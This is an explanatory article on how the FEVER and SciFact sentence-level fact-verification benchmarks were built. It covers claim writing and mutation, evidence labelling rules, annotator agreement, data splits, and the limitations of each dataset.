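# FEVER and SciFact: how two sentence-level fact-verification benchmarks were built, and their known limitations

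## What a benchmark with sentence-level evidence tests

Fact verification is the task of checking a written claim against a body of text and identifying the sentences that support or refute it. FEVER (2018) and SciFact (2020) are benchmarks for this task. Each has a fixed set of claims, answers that people worked out in advance, and a scoring rule for comparing systems. For each claim, a system must return a label and, unless it finds no usable evidence, the sentences that justify the label.

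Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) released FEVER (Fact Extraction and VERification), a dataset of 185,445 claims. Annotators wrote the claims by rewording and altering sentences from Wikipedia, and in a separate pass checked them against the opening sections of Wikipedia pages. The claims are short and cover the range of topics found in an encyclopedia. One example from the annotators' guidelines is "Keanu Reeves has acted in a Shakespeare play."

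SciFact applies the task to biomedical research. For *Fact or Fiction* (2020), Wadden, Lin and colleagues had annotators, mostly life sciences students, write 1,409 claims about scientific findings and check them against 5,183 abstracts. SciFact is less than a hundredth of FEVER's size, partly because ordinary crowd workers cannot write or check such claims.

### A claim and its evidence

One claim in FEVER is "The Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA." A claim is a single declarative sentence that a system must check against a corpus, a fixed collection of documents. FEVER's corpus is a copy of Wikipedia from June 2017. One sentence on the page about the Los Angeles riots gives "Rodney King riots" as another name for the events of 1992 and places them in Los Angeles County. A sentence on the page about the county states that it is the most populous in the country.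 A system needs both sentences to verify the claim.

An evidence set is a minimal group of sentences that together support or refute a claim. A claim may have several such sets, and a system needs to find only one. In FEVER, about 17% of claims need more than one sentence, and about 12% need sentences from more than one page.

The riots claim gets the label Supported. Bekoulis, Papagiannopoulou and Deligiannis (2020), in *A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification*, illustrate Refuted with the claim "Rogue appears in Canadian comic books" and a Wikipedia sentence that describes Rogue as a superhero in American comic books. A character can appear in both, but FEVER's annotators worked to a standard of strong reason to believe, which is looser than proof. The third label, called Not Enough Information (NEI) in FEVER and NoInfo in SciFact, covers claims that the evidence neither supports nor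 refutes.

These labels describe how a claim relates to a text, so they are not "true" and "false". Thorne and colleagues avoided those words because they did not regard Wikipedia as the only source worth consulting. *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021) gives a more general reason, which is that most systems assume the source is reliable and test only whether the claim agrees with it. The source may also be inconsistent. In FEVER's copy of Wikipedia, one page ranked Pakistan's GDP 41st in the world and another ranked it 42nd.

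Wadden and colleagues are more cautious and label each claim against a single abstract, because deciding whether a scientific claim holds across a whole literature would take a team of experts and a systematic review. SciFact's counterpart to FEVER's evidence set is the rationale, a minimal group of sentences from one abstract that, read in context, implies or contradicts the claim. For the claim "Rapamycin slows aging in fruit flies", the rationale reports that feeding the drug to adult *Drosophila* lengthened their lives. A system has to know that *Drosophila* is a fruit fly, which the rationale does not mention.

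### Three stages

Most systems work in three stages: they find documents that might bear on the claim, select the relevant sentences, and decide the label from those sentences. The baseline system that Thorne and colleagues published with FEVER first fetches the five Wikipedia pages closest to the claim by TF-IDF, a measure of word overlap that gives rare words more weight. It then uses the same measure to choose five sentences from those pages, and a trained classifier reads the claim with the sentences and outputs a label. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) reports that most of the 23 teams in that year's competition on the dataset kept the three stages and improved the parts. The SciFact baseline also has three stages, but it uses abstracts instead of pages.

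Errors accumulate across the baseline's stages. On FEVER's development set (the part of the data that researchers use for tuning), the five pages the baseline retrieved held complete evidence for 55.3% of the claims that needed any, and the five sentences it then selected held complete evidence for 44.2%. Thorne and colleagues also tested the classifier in an oracle setting, giving it the evidence sentences chosen by human annotators. It labelled 80.8% of claims correctly, against 52.1% with the sentences found by the first two stages.

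Finding evidence is hard partly because a false claim makes a poor search query. A sentence that calls Kauai the oldest Hawaiian island can refute "Fiji's largest island is Kauai", but the claim doesn't mention Hawaii. Unlike most questions, which contain the words that lead to their answers, a false claim may contain words, such as "Fiji", that lead a search away from the evidence.

The third stage is an older task called textual entailment, or natural language inference, in which a system decides whether one piece of text implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) supplied the sentence pairs on which many such systems trained. Judging the riots claim against the two Los Angeles sentences is entailment, while fact verification also requires finding those sentences. Training on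 entailment does not automatically carry over to FEVER, even when the search is already done. When Thorne and colleagues gave a model trained on the 2015 corpus FEVER claims with the right sentences, it labeled 38.5% correctly, compared with about 33% for guessing.

### Earlier datasets, and the case for sentences

The datasets before 2018 each lacked some part of this. *Fact Checking* (Vlachos and Riedel, 2014) started with 221 statements already rated by journalists at PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, and Channel 4, a British broadcaster. Vlachos and Riedel kept 106, dropping predictions, claims about causes and anything else they thought nobody could assess objectively, though later papers often quote the 221. They recorded the journalists' sources but left out the written analyses, because their tone gave away the verdict. The sources ranged from spreadsheets to PDF reports,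 which are awkward for software to process, and 106 examples are far too few to train on.

Wang (2017), in *Liar, Liar Pants on Fire*, solved the problem of size by collecting about 12,800 PolitiFact statements, rated on a six-step scale from "pants on fire" to "true". Each came with an editor's justification, but Wang's classifiers used only the statement and some facts about the speaker, such as party and job. The best classifier was right 27.4% of the time, compared with 20.8% for always choosing the most common label. Vlachos and Riedel had expected this kind of result, because a politician's sentence does not contain the knowledge needed to check it.

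The Fake News Challenge of 2017 did include evidence. Its 50 teams worked with 300 claims and roughly 2,600 news articles, and a system had to decide whether an article agreed with a headline, disagreed with it, discussed the same topic or was unrelated. But the organisers supplied the article, so systems did not have to search for it, and they did not have to identify a sentence as evidence. *A Retrospective Analysis of the Fake News Challenge Stance Detection Task* (Hanselowski, PVS and colleagues, 2018) also found a weakness in the scoring. Nearly three quarters of the pairs were unrelated headlines and articles that the organisers had matched at random, and these were easy to spot. A system that spotted them all and answered "discusses" to everything else would have scored 0.833, above the winner's 0.820.

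FEVER requires a system both to search for evidence and to identify the sentences that justify its verdict. One reason to ask for sentences is that a person can check them. Vlachos and Riedel had argued that users would trust a verdict only if an analysis came with it, but they left the analysis out of their own task because nobody could say exactly what the correct one was. A list of sentences provides less than an analysis, but a program can compare it with the sentences annotators chose.

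The other reason to require evidence is to avoid giving credit for guesses. The survey *Automated Fact Checking* (Thorne and Vlachos, 2018) notes that a system with no evidence can only go by how a claim is worded, and that FEVER counts a correct label with the wrong evidence as a wrong answer. On the test set, the FEVER baseline chose the right label for 50.9% of claims, but for only 31.9% when it also had to return the right sentences. A lucky guess of NEI still counts as correct, since that label needs no evidence.

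A correct list of sentences shows that the system found the evidence, but not that it used the evidence to choose the label. A classifier could receive the right sentences and still rely on the wording of the claim. Guo and colleagues call the display of retrieved evidence a rather weak form of justification because it leaves out the reasoning from the sentences to the verdict.

### Precision, recall, F1 and kappa

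Precision is the share of a system's results that are correct, and recall is the share of all correct results that the system returns. If annotators marked two sentences for a claim and a system returns five, including both marked ones, its precision is 2/5, or 0.4, and its recall is 2/2, or 1. If it returned only one sentence, and that sentence was marked, its precision would be 1 and its recall 0.5.

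F1 combines the two numbers into one:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The first system's F1 is 0.57 and the second's is 0.67. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two. The search textbook that Stanford NLP hosts online explains why an ordinary average is unsuitable. A system that returns every document in the corpus has perfect recall, so its ordinary average is at least 50%, but if one document in 10,000 is relevant, its F1 is 0.02%. Plain accuracy is also unsuitable because almost every document is irrelevant to a given query, so a system that returns nothing is right about nearly all of them.

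FEVER's baseline had a precision of 10.79% and a recall of 45.89%, for an F1 of 17.47%. The precision is low partly because the system always returned five sentences, so its precision could not exceed 20% for a claim with one sentence marked as evidence.

Kappa measures agreement between people, and bears on how far to trust the answers in the first place. Two annotators who label at random will still agree some of the time, and kappa takes that out:

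kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In a worked example from Stanford NLP's *Assessing relevance*, part of the same textbook, two judges decide whether each of 400 documents is relevant. Both say yes to 300 and no to 70, and they disagree on 30, so they agree 92.5% of the time. But about 79% of their answers are yes, and two people who say yes that often would agree about 66.5% of the time by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.925 − 0.665) / (1 − 0.665), or 0.776. As a rule of thumb, the textbook treats a value above 0.8 as good, 0.67 to 0.8 as fair, and anything lower as a doubtful basis for an evaluation.

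FEVER's label agreement is 0.68 (Fleiss' kappa), from five annotators on each of about 7,500 claims. SciFact's is 0.75 (Cohen's kappa), from 232 claim-abstract pairs that a second annotator labelled independently. Both fall in the fair band, FEVER only just, and the gap between them does not mean much because the two statistics differ. A single kappa can also hide low agreement on harder cases. Hanselowski and colleagues had five people label 200 pairs from the Fake News Challenge and got 0.686, close to FEVER's score, but agreement dropped to 0.218 without the easy "unrelated" pairs.

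### Documents that nobody judged

Calculating precision and recall requires knowing which documents are right. People can read everything in a small collection, but SciFact already has about 7.3 million possible pairs of claim and abstract, which is too many to read.

The standard way to handle incomplete relevance judgments in search research is pooling, in which several systems run the same query, people judge the top results from each, and the scoring treats every other document as irrelevant. A document that no annotator has checked for a given claim is called unjudged. If it does bear on the claim, it is a false negative, meaning correct evidence that counts as wrong because nobody recorded it. Suppose a system returns ten documents, of which annotators have marked four as relevant, rejected three and never seen three. Its measured precision is 0.4. If two of the three unseen documents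 are relevant, its true precision is 0.6, so the missing judgments have lowered its score by a third.

Annotators also overlook sentences that would serve as evidence. For the FEVER claim "Akshay Kumar is an actor", an annotator with no suggested time limit found 34 further evidence sentences, most of them film credits. An overlooked sentence can also make the label wrong. FEVER's annotators marked a claim NEI when they found no evidence, so a system that finds the missing sentence and answers Supported is scored wrong on the label too.

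FEVER's annotators started from the page about the claim's subject and the pages linked from it, and could add others. SciFact's annotators read only the abstracts cited by the source of the claim, and the scoring treats the rest of the 5,183 abstracts as irrelevant. Neither dataset initially used pooling to find evidence.

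## How FEVER was built

Annotators built FEVER in two separate tasks. In the first, they turned sentences from Wikipedia into claims. In the second, they judged each claim against Wikipedia, knowing which page it came from but not which sentence. Seeing the original sentence would have given them an answer and little reason to look for more evidence. Without it, they found more than one suitable evidence sentence for 31.75% of the claims.

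Amazon funded the work, and an outside annotation service recruited and managed a team of 50, all native speakers of American English. According to *Evidence-based verification and correction of textual claims* (Thorne, 2022), the doctoral thesis of FEVER's first author, two testers first worked through early versions of the instructions without help, which exposed gaps. The team then grew to full size over about four weeks for each job. Annotators discussed hard cases in a private chatroom and took whatever they couldn't settle to a weekly meeting.

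### Writing the claims

Annotators wrote FEVER's claims from sentences in the June 2017 copy of Wikipedia. Thorne and colleagues sampled these sentences from the introductions of about 50,000 pages (the 5,000 most visited and the pages they linked to). Introductions here are the text above the table of contents or the first subheading. They contain many facts in little text, so annotators could write usable claims from them and find evidence in them quickly.

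An annotator received a randomly chosen sentence and wrote claims from it, each stating a single fact about the subject of the sentence's page. Each claim had to name that subject rather than use "he" or "the country", and could not include hedges like "might be". Annotators did not have to check whether the sentence was true.

Next to each Wikipedia sentence, Thorne and colleagues showed annotators a "dictionary" of the terms linked in that sentence, with the first sentence of each linked page. Annotators could use those facts in their claims as well. This was a compromise between two problems. Claims that only restate a sentence are easy to verify because a program can match the words, but if annotators could add anything they knew, many claims would be impossible to check against Wikipedia.

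One source sentence lists Pakistan, China, Nepal, Bhutan, Myanmar and Bangladesh as India's land neighbours. An annotator used it to write "India borders 6 countries." Another claim was that India shares a border with the world's most populous country, which relies on a fact about China that appears only in the dictionary. A system needs one sentence to verify the first claim, but needs a sentence about India and a sentence about China to verify the second. The dictionary could also lead annotators to word claims less like the source. An annotator used a sentence about Canada's forest and tundra, and an entry describing tundra as a place where cold hinders tree growth, to write "In some areas of Canada, it is difficult for trees to grow."

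### Six mutations

The same annotator then rewrote each claim in up to six ways, which Thorne and colleagues called mutations. They adapted these from work on natural logic, in which a program edits a sentence piece by piece and tracks whether the result still follows from the original. The annotators' guidelines illustrate all six with the claim "Barack Obama toured the UK." The table below gives these examples with the spelling tidied.

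| Mutation | New claim | Relation to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase | President Obama visited some places in the United Kingdom. | Same meaning |
| Negate | Obama has never been to the UK before. | Contradicts it |
| Substitute something similar | Barack Obama visited France. | Swaps one country for another |
| Substitute something dissimilar | Barack Obama attended the White House Correspondents' Dinner. | Swaps a country for a political event |
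| Make more specific | Barack Obama made a state visit to London. | Implies the original |
| Make more general | Barack Obama visited a country in the EU. | Follows from the original |

A mutated claim can be true or false. If the original is true, the rephrased and more general versions are also true, and the negated version is false. The other three types of mutation can produce either. For example, a claim that Obama visited another country remains true if the country is changed to France. The claims therefore had to be labelled in a separate task. Annotators could use their own knowledge when mutating a claim, as long as public sources could settle whether the result was true. They had about a minute for each mutation and could leave any of them blank.

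About 82% of the claims that annotators wrote are mutations, and the rest are unaltered originals. Each kind of mutation makes up 13% to 14% of the claims. For *Evidence-based Factual Error Correction* (2021), Thorne and Vlachos released the unmodified facts behind a large part of the dataset. Of the 79,970 training claims paired with such a fact, 47% are Supported, 25% Refuted and 27% NEI.

Annotators had the most trouble with negation. In trials, most struggled to negate a claim without adding "not". A classifier trained on a dataset full of such claims would learn that "not" means Refuted. Thorne and colleagues therefore gave many more examples, showed all six mutation types on one screen, and highlighted any mutation containing "not" to discourage the word's use. They also provided a small diagram of how things fall into classes, to help annotators tell a similar substitute from a dissimilar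 one.

The changes seem to have reduced the use of "not". In Thorne's count of common word pairs, "is not" occurs 1,466 times in the training data, equal to 1.3% of the number of Supported and Refuted claims, although 14% of all the claims written were negations. The count leaves out "was not", "never" and many other ways to negate, so it doesn't measure how much the annotators varied their negations. The wording of the claims still gives clues to their labels.

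The annotators who later labelled the claims could flag bad ones, and the team removed those. They flagged 12.4% of the dissimilar substitutions as ambiguous, compared with 1.6% of the original claims. Some substitutions produced nonsense, such as a claim about articulated trucks in which "cat" had replaced "truck". Generalising produced claims too vague to check, such as "Chris Evans worked." and "The Godfather Part II is a work." Across all types, Thorne gives the share flagged as vague or ambiguous as 5.5%, compared with 6.63% in the 2018 paper.

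The remaining claims are short, with a mean length of 9.4 tokens (words and punctuation marks). This is close to the mean of 8.3 in the 2015 entailment corpus, whose annotators also wrote their sentences for the task.

### Labelling the claims

For each claim, the labelling screen showed the introduction of the page about the claim's subject, split into sentences. Annotators expanded each relevant sentence to see sentences from the pages it linked to. If the sentence alone settled the claim, they pressed Supports or Refutes. If it settled the claim only in combination with others, they first ticked the smallest group of extra sentences needed. They then continued down the page, recording each further find as a separate evidence set. When several extra sentences would work equally well, as in a list of films, they ticked only the first, so the dataset omits some valid evidence.

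Annotators could also add evidence from pages other than the subject's page and those it linked to. One example in the guidelines is the claim "Colin Firth is a Gemini." Firth's page gives his birthday, 10 September 1960, but doesn't explain the zodiac. The annotator finds the page on Gemini with a search engine, pastes its address into a box, and selects the sentence that gives the sign's dates as 21 May to 21 June. Together, the two sentences refute the claim.

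Annotators judged whether the evidence was enough by asking whether the selected sentences alone gave them strong reason to believe or disbelieve the claim and, if they weren't sure, what they would have to add. The wording of this standard varies. The body of the 2018 paper uses "strong reason" for Supported and "stronger reason" for Refuted, the guidelines use "stronger reason" for both, and Thorne's thesis uses "strong" for both. Read literally, "stronger" requires only that the evidence favor one side, while "strong" requires it to meet a threshold.

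Annotators could apply common sense, but any knowledge of the world had to come from a sentence they could cite. For the claim "John McCain is a conservative", one sentence identifies McCain as the Republican nominee for president in 2008, and another, from the party's page, gives its ideology as conservatism. An annotator who already knew McCain's politics still had to select both. Even together, the two sentences don't prove the claim, because a nominee's views can differ from the party's.

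Thorne and colleagues set no time limit but advised annotators to spend no more than two to three minutes on a claim. In a Czech project that reused FEVER's mutation types, described in *CsFEVER and CTKFacts* (2022), labelling took 65 seconds on average, with a median of 40. The Czech annotators selected whole paragraphs, though, which is probably quicker than picking out sentences. Two minutes therefore seems like plenty for a claim with an obvious source.

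FEVER's NotEnoughInfo (NEI) label is meant for claims that could not be supported or refuted by "any amount of information in Wikipedia". Nobody can search millions of pages in three minutes, so in practice the label means that one annotator looked and found nothing, which doesn't establish that there is no evidence. NEI claims also come with no evidence sentences, so anyone training a classifier on them has to supply some.

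Annotators chose NEI if other public information might settle a claim. If no public source could, because the claim was vague, personal or implausible, they flagged it and it was removed from the dataset. Thorne counts this as a limitation because a system trained on FEVER gets no examples of unverifiable claims and so cannot learn to recognise them.

### Conventions that fix the labels

When Thorne and colleagues checked the finished data, the most common error they found was a label with too little evidence to support it. They had tried to prevent this by telling annotators to err on the side of caution, using the example claim "Shakira is Canadian." A person can hold two citizenships, so Wikipedia's description of Shakira as a Colombian singer does not refute the claim, though many people would think it does. The right label is NEI unless there is more explicit evidence, such as a sentence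 reporting that Canada had denied her citizenship.

The team did not apply this caution consistently. The claim about Rogue and Canadian comic books is labelled Refuted, and the guidelines themselves treat "Water occurs artificially" as refuted by a sentence that begins "It also occurs in nature", even though "also" allows for water to occur in other ways. A system that reasoned strictly would answer NEI to both claims and be marked wrong.

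Refuting a claim takes more assumptions than supporting one, because a page that fails to mention something does not deny it. Some of the extra rules that annotators drew up after conferring with the organisers deal with this, and others settle points about counting, dates and vague words:

- A list of someone's films or jobs is not complete. The description of a person as an actor doesn't refute the claim that the person was a lawyer.
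- To refute "[Person] was in [film]", an annotator needed evidence that the person was born after its release, or made their acting debut at least a few years after it.
- Someone who won five Academy Awards also won three.
- Tense doesn't matter unless the claim names a time. "Neil Armstrong is an astronaut" counts as Supported, but "Neil Armstrong was an astronaut in 2013" counts as Refuted, because he was dead by then.
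- Claims with words like "many", "several" or "popular" are ambiguous, and annotators flagged them.

These are reasonable choices, but a different team could have made others, and a system can learn them only from the examples.

Ambiguous names raise a similar problem. An annotator would readily accept a sentence about David Beckham's European debut for Manchester United as support for the claim "David Beckham was with United", but Wikipedia has pages for many things called United, including an airline. The annotators could tell which one the claim meant because they had the subject's page, whereas a system starts with only the claim. Thorne and colleagues published that page with the data but argued that developers should use it only to train and tune systems. On the test claims, a system has to identify the right United without it.

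Annotators could also use a page's title to interpret a sentence, but the interface did not record when they did. The first McCain sentence reads "He was the Republican nominee for the 2008 U.S. presidential election," and only the page title makes clear who "He" is. In the dataset's listing on the hosting site Hugging Face, each piece of evidence has a page address and a sentence number, so a system can recover the title. But it can't tell from the data whether the verdict depended on the title, and a classifier that reads the selected sentence without it may lack a fact that the annotator had.

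### Size, splits and agreement

The 185,445 claims fall into four parts.

| Part | Supported | Refuted | NEI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 80,035 | 29,775 | 35,639 | 145,449 |
| Development | 3,333 | 3,333 | 3,333 | 9,999 |
| Test | 3,333 | 3,333 | 3,333 | 9,999 |
| Reserved for the 2018 competition | 6,666 | 6,666 | 6,666 | 19,998 |

Supported claims make up 55% of the training data, roughly as expected from the writing process. About 45% of the claims written are originals, rephrasings or generalisations, which are normally true. Some of the substituted or more specific claims are also true, and only negation reliably produces a contradiction.

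The organisers balanced the classes in the other three parts by randomly discarding claims from the larger ones. A system that gives every claim the same label is therefore right on a third of the test claims, whereas always answering Supported would score 55% on the training data. Unless the training data is rebalanced, a classifier also learns from a much higher proportion of Supported claims than the test set contains.

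FEVER puts all claims written from the same Wikipedia page in the same split, so a system can't do well on the test set by memorising facts about subjects in the training set. Claims in different splits can still need evidence from the same linked page, because the rule covers only the pages the claims were written from.

For the competition, Thorne and colleagues merged the original development and test sets into a single development set of 19,998 claims and used the reserved claims as the new test set. "The FEVER test set" can therefore mean either the original test set or the competition's, which is harder. The same baseline system scored 31.87% on the original and 27.45% on the competition's, counting only answers with correct evidence.

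The 2018 paper's exact shares are 16.82% for claims that need several sentences and 12.15% for claims that draw on more than one page. Thorne's thesis gives the first figure as a share of evidence sets instead, which is consistent with his table of set sizes, where about 175,000 of about 211,000 evidence sets contain a single sentence. In the same table, 19.1% of the Supported and Refuted claims have more than one evidence set. The share of claims with more than one suitable sentence is higher, at 31.75%, because it also includes claims whose only evidence set has several sentences.

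FEVER's annotators agreed on labels with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.6841. Thorne and colleagues found this encouraging because the 2015 entailment corpus had reached only 0.7 on an easier task, in which annotators were given the evidence. *FEVEROUS* (2021), a later dataset whose annotators searched whole Wikipedia pages, including tables, helps explain the disagreement. Its overall agreement was slightly lower than FEVER's, but agreement among annotators who had chosen identical evidence was 0.92. If FEVER's annotators behaved the same way, most of their disagreements arose because they had found different evidence.

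### Introductions, popular pages and a 2017 snapshot

Using only introductions kept the labelling fast but narrowed what the labels mean. Annotators saw only introductions, even for pages they added themselves, so a claim settled later in an article could be labelled NEI. Introductions also state plain facts more densely than most writing. Thorne expects that systems trained on them may be limited in the reasoning they can do, and notes that text alone doesn't support the counting and trend comparisons that professional fact-checkers do with figures. FEVEROUS, which Thorne advised on, used full pages and tables partly for this reason.

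Because FEVER drew on popular pages, many of its claims are about actors, films and other things that large numbers of people look up. "Was born", "an american" and "starred in" are among the most common word pairs in the training claims. Thorne warns that a system built on FEVER may be unreliable on topics the dataset barely covers, and that people may want to check quite different kinds of facts.

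A page's popularity is also a clue to whether it contains the evidence. Systems search a copy of Wikipedia with 5,416,537 pages, but the claims come from about 50,000 of them, less than 1%. The University of North Carolina team that won the 2018 competition used page-view statistics to help rank candidate pages. This works partly because people usually mean the more visited page when two share a name, and partly because Thorne and colleagues drew FEVER's claims from popular pages. Page views would be a poorer guide for claims about obscure subjects.

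FEVER uses Wikipedia text frozen in June 2017, so the correct answers do not change and researchers can compare systems built years apart. But the frozen text matches current Wikipedia less well as time passes. *KILT* (Petroni, Piktus and colleagues, 2020) moved FEVER and ten other datasets to a single Wikipedia snapshot from August 2019. The researchers searched for each item's old evidence passage in the new copy of the page, and dropped development and test items when the best match was too different. This removed 18% of them on average, excluding datasets for entity linking (matching a name to its Wikipedia page). The figure is not for FEVER alone, but FEVER's snapshot was only about two years older than theirs. They also kept only items with evidence in the snapshot, so their version of FEVER has no NEI claims and scores on it are not comparable with scores on the original.

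Two of the guidelines' examples are now out of date. The general version of the Obama claim relied on the UK being in the EU, which it left in 2020. The claim that India shares a border with the world's most populous country was true in 2017, when that country was China, but India has since overtaken it. A system using current population figures would reject such a claim, and FEVER's scoring would mark that answer wrong.

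## How SciFact was built

FEVER's annotators wrote claims from Wikipedia sentences, while SciFact's used sentences in which scientists cite other papers. Wadden and colleagues call these sentences citances. A citance contains an expert's assertion about a published finding and cites the papers where the evidence should be. Claims found on the web rarely include such references.

One citance calls for research on a possible link between a signalling pathway in fat tissue and atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease. It mentions in passing, with two references, that large genetic studies have shown the major role of IL-6, a protein involved in inflammation. An annotator turned this remark into the claim "IL-6 signaling plays a major role in atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease."

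### From a citation to a claim

Wadden and colleagues chose the cited papers first. They started with S2ORC, an open collection of millions of scientific articles, and kept those with at least 10 citations and freely available full text. They then randomly sampled articles from a hand-picked list of respected journals, such as *Cell*, *Nature*, *JAMA* and the *BMJ*, and looked up sentences in other papers that cited these "seed articles". When such a sentence also cited papers outside the seed set, they added those papers to the corpus too, whatever journal they came from.

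This produced 741 cited papers, including 89 from *Nature Medicine*, 79 from *JAMA*, 60 from the *BMJ* and 51 from *Cell*. In *SciFact-Open*, Wadden, Lo and colleagues (2022) describe the original corpus as skewed toward highly cited articles from "high-impact" journals. A system that does well on it has had little exposure to obscure or badly written abstracts.

The annotator saw the citance in its surrounding text, but not the cited paper's abstract, and wrote up to three claims from the citance. For the IL-6 claim, the annotator dropped the call for future studies and spelled out "CVD". Because annotators hadn't seen the abstract, they couldn't copy its wording, which is one reason a claim may mention fruit flies when its evidence mentions only *Drosophila*.

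Each claim had to state one finding about one aspect of a scientific entity or process and be checkable from a single source. "The R0 of the novel coronavirus is 2.5" qualifies (R0 is the average number of people one case infects), but a statement about what governments should do does not. Annotators had to split a sentence about how far coronavirus droplets travel and how long they stay in the air into two claims.

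Fifteen undergraduates and four graduate students, all in the life sciences, wrote the claims along with four experts in scientific NLP (natural language processing applied to research papers). The students trained in person and then worked remotely, and the experts sent back weak claims for rewriting. The experts rated one undergraduate's claims highly, and that student proofread all the claims at the end. Some errors remained, including an item in the development set that consists of two full sentences about proteins that bind to messenger RNA, and a claim in the Hugging Face listing that begins "1-1% of colorectal cancer patients".

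### Making claims that are false

A paper normally supports the sentence that cites it, so claims written from citation sentences (citances) include many Supported claims and hardly any Refuted ones. Wadden and colleagues therefore had an NLP expert write negated versions. The expert skipped claims that could not be negated naturally without a give-away word such as "not". Most of the negations reverse the direction of an effect. For example, "A high microerythrocyte count protects against severe anemia" becomes "A high microerythrocyte count raises vulnerability to severe anemia".

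A negated claim did not automatically get the label Refuted. The claims are available in the *SciFact* repository, which the Allen Institute for AI maintains. In the development set, one claim links the protein ALDH1 to a poorer prognosis in breast cancer and another links it to better outcomes. The same sentence, which describes 577 tumours, supports the first and refutes the second. But "Cold exposure increases BAT recruitment" and "Cold exposure reduces BAT recruitment" (BAT is brown fat) both have the label NoInfo, because the cited abstract doesn't settle the question.

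Reversing an effect keeps the original claim's technical terms. A search for the false ALDH1 claim can therefore find the right abstract about as easily as a search for the true one, whereas FEVER's false claim about Fiji and Kauai leads a search to pages about the wrong islands. Relevant evidence is probably easier to find for SciFact's false claims than for FEVER's, even if SciFact's are harder to judge.

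The method avoids "not" but can leave a subtler clue to the label. The development set includes the Refuted claim "High cardiopulmonary fitness causes increased mortality rate", which most people would doubt without reading any abstract. When a published finding agrees with common knowledge, its reversal contradicts common knowledge, and a model given only the claim might use that to predict the label.

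Later datasets generated refuted claims automatically. *SciClaimHunt* (2025) has about 109,000 claims, 57% of them Refuted, and made some of the refuted ones by changing the numbers or named entities in true claims. COVID-Fact replaced important words automatically, and *MultiVerS* (2021) describes COVID-Fact's labels as somewhat noisy as a result. SciFact's manual method limited the dataset's size but let the expert drop claims that didn't work.

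### Judging one abstract at a time

Wadden and colleagues used three NLP experts and ten life sciences students for labelling, which was a separate task. Each annotator had to pass a ten-question quiz, and an NLP expert then reviewed their submissions until satisfied that the annotator was reliable. Approved annotators reviewed each other's work, with graduate students generally checking undergraduates' work.

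Annotators saw one claim and one cited abstract at a time, so a claim with two references, like the one about IL-6, made two pairs. They labelled each pair Supported, Refuted or NoInfo and, for the first two labels, marked every valid rationale. Under SciFact's *Evidence annotation guide*, annotators were to consider whether someone shown only the chosen sentences could reasonably conclude that the claim was true or false. Two rationales in the same abstract could not share a sentence.

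One claim is that antibiotics weaken resistance to the gut bacterium *Clostridium difficile* by changing the microbiome. The abstract paired with it has two rationales of one sentence each. The first is the opening statement about the effects of antibiotics, and the second reports the study's own results. Both count because, under the guide, a definitive sentence about earlier work is as acceptable as a new finding.

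Annotators were to take the authors at their word and ignore any doubts about a study's methods. The guide has further rules for cases where claim and evidence don't quite match:

- Evidence about a special case supports the general claim. "Smoking causes lung cancer in men" supports "Smoking causes cancer", because people who say the latter rarely mean every form of cancer.
- Evidence for a general claim only partly supports a specific one. "Smoking causes cancer" does not establish that smoking causes pancreatic cancer in men.
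- A number must be very close to match. For "20,000 Americans have asthma", a figure of 20,011 is full support, 18,102 is partial support, and 150,000 is a contradiction.
- Simple counterfactuals count as evidence. If giving mice a molecule cures a disease, that supports the claim that mice lacking it get the disease.

The special-case rule works better for the smoking example than for some others. Under it, for instance, a trial that found a drug safe in young men would support the claim that the drug is safe.

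In pilot work, annotators could also label evidence as partly supporting or partly refuting a claim. One claim was that antibiotics acting on the gut microbiome lower fatty acid levels in patients on high-fat diets, but the abstract reported the effect in mice. An annotator would choose the partial label and edit the claim until the evidence fully supported it. Cohen's kappa for this five-label scheme was only 0.48, mostly because annotators disagreed about what was partial, and Wadden and colleagues removed the partly supported claims and published them separately with the edits. Mismatches between mice and people are common in biomedicine, so SciFact has fewer partial matches between claims and evidence than the literature it samples.

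They dropped a second distinction for the same reason. Annotators originally marked both primary sentences, which state the finding, and supplemental sentences, which give context such as the species or drug studied. Kappa for the supplemental sentences was 0.45, and the released rationales leave them out. In the guide's example, the sentence "The intervention decreased headache frequency by 50%" supports a claim about aspirin only if the reader has seen an earlier sentence naming the drug. A classifier that reads only the rationale may therefore lack information that the annotator had, much like a FEVER classifier given "He was the Republican nominee" without the page title.

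### Why pairs, and why abstracts

Wadden and colleagues labelled each pair of claim and abstract, partly to avoid a systematic review of each claim and partly because a scientific claim may still be under investigation, and studies of it can disagree. For example, they tried their baseline system on 36 COVID-19 claims, including one that the drug combination lopinavir/ritonavir had shown favourable results against coronavirus. For that claim, the system returned one abstract about a Korean patient whose viral load fell after treatment and another stating that the drugs had reportedly failed. A single label for the claim would have hidden this disagreement.

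Pradeep, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Scientific Claim Verification with VerT5erini*, point out that no claim in SciFact has one abstract that supports it and another that refutes it. SciFact's format allows for such disagreement between studies, but a system trained on the data gets no practice in handling it.

Checking each claim against one source also made annotation easier. Wadden and colleagues argue that searching several sources per claim tires annotators and lowers the quality of their labels. Using abstracts also reduced the reading, since SciFact annotators had to find every valid rationale in each document. The full papers used in SciClaimHunt average about 4,500 words and 265 sentences. Researchers could extend SciFact to whole papers, because the seed articles all have free full text.

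An abstract leaves out much of what a paper reports. Scientists often cite a paper for a detail in its results section, and if the abstract omits that detail, an annotator who reads only the abstract has to label the claim-abstract pair NoInfo.

### Distractor abstracts

A search among 741 abstracts would have been too easy, so Wadden and colleagues added others. Adding all of S2ORC would have brought in many papers relevant to the claims that the citing authors hadn't known about or that came out later, and scoring would have treated these as wrong answers. A small random sample would have caused few such errors, but unrelated abstracts share few words with the claims, so even a crude search could have ruled them out.

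For each citance, Wadden and colleagues added five distractor papers that the same article cited in a different paragraph. These papers tend to cover related subjects, which makes the search harder. The scientists who wrote the article also knew about these papers, and would presumably have cited them alongside the claim if they had been relevant.

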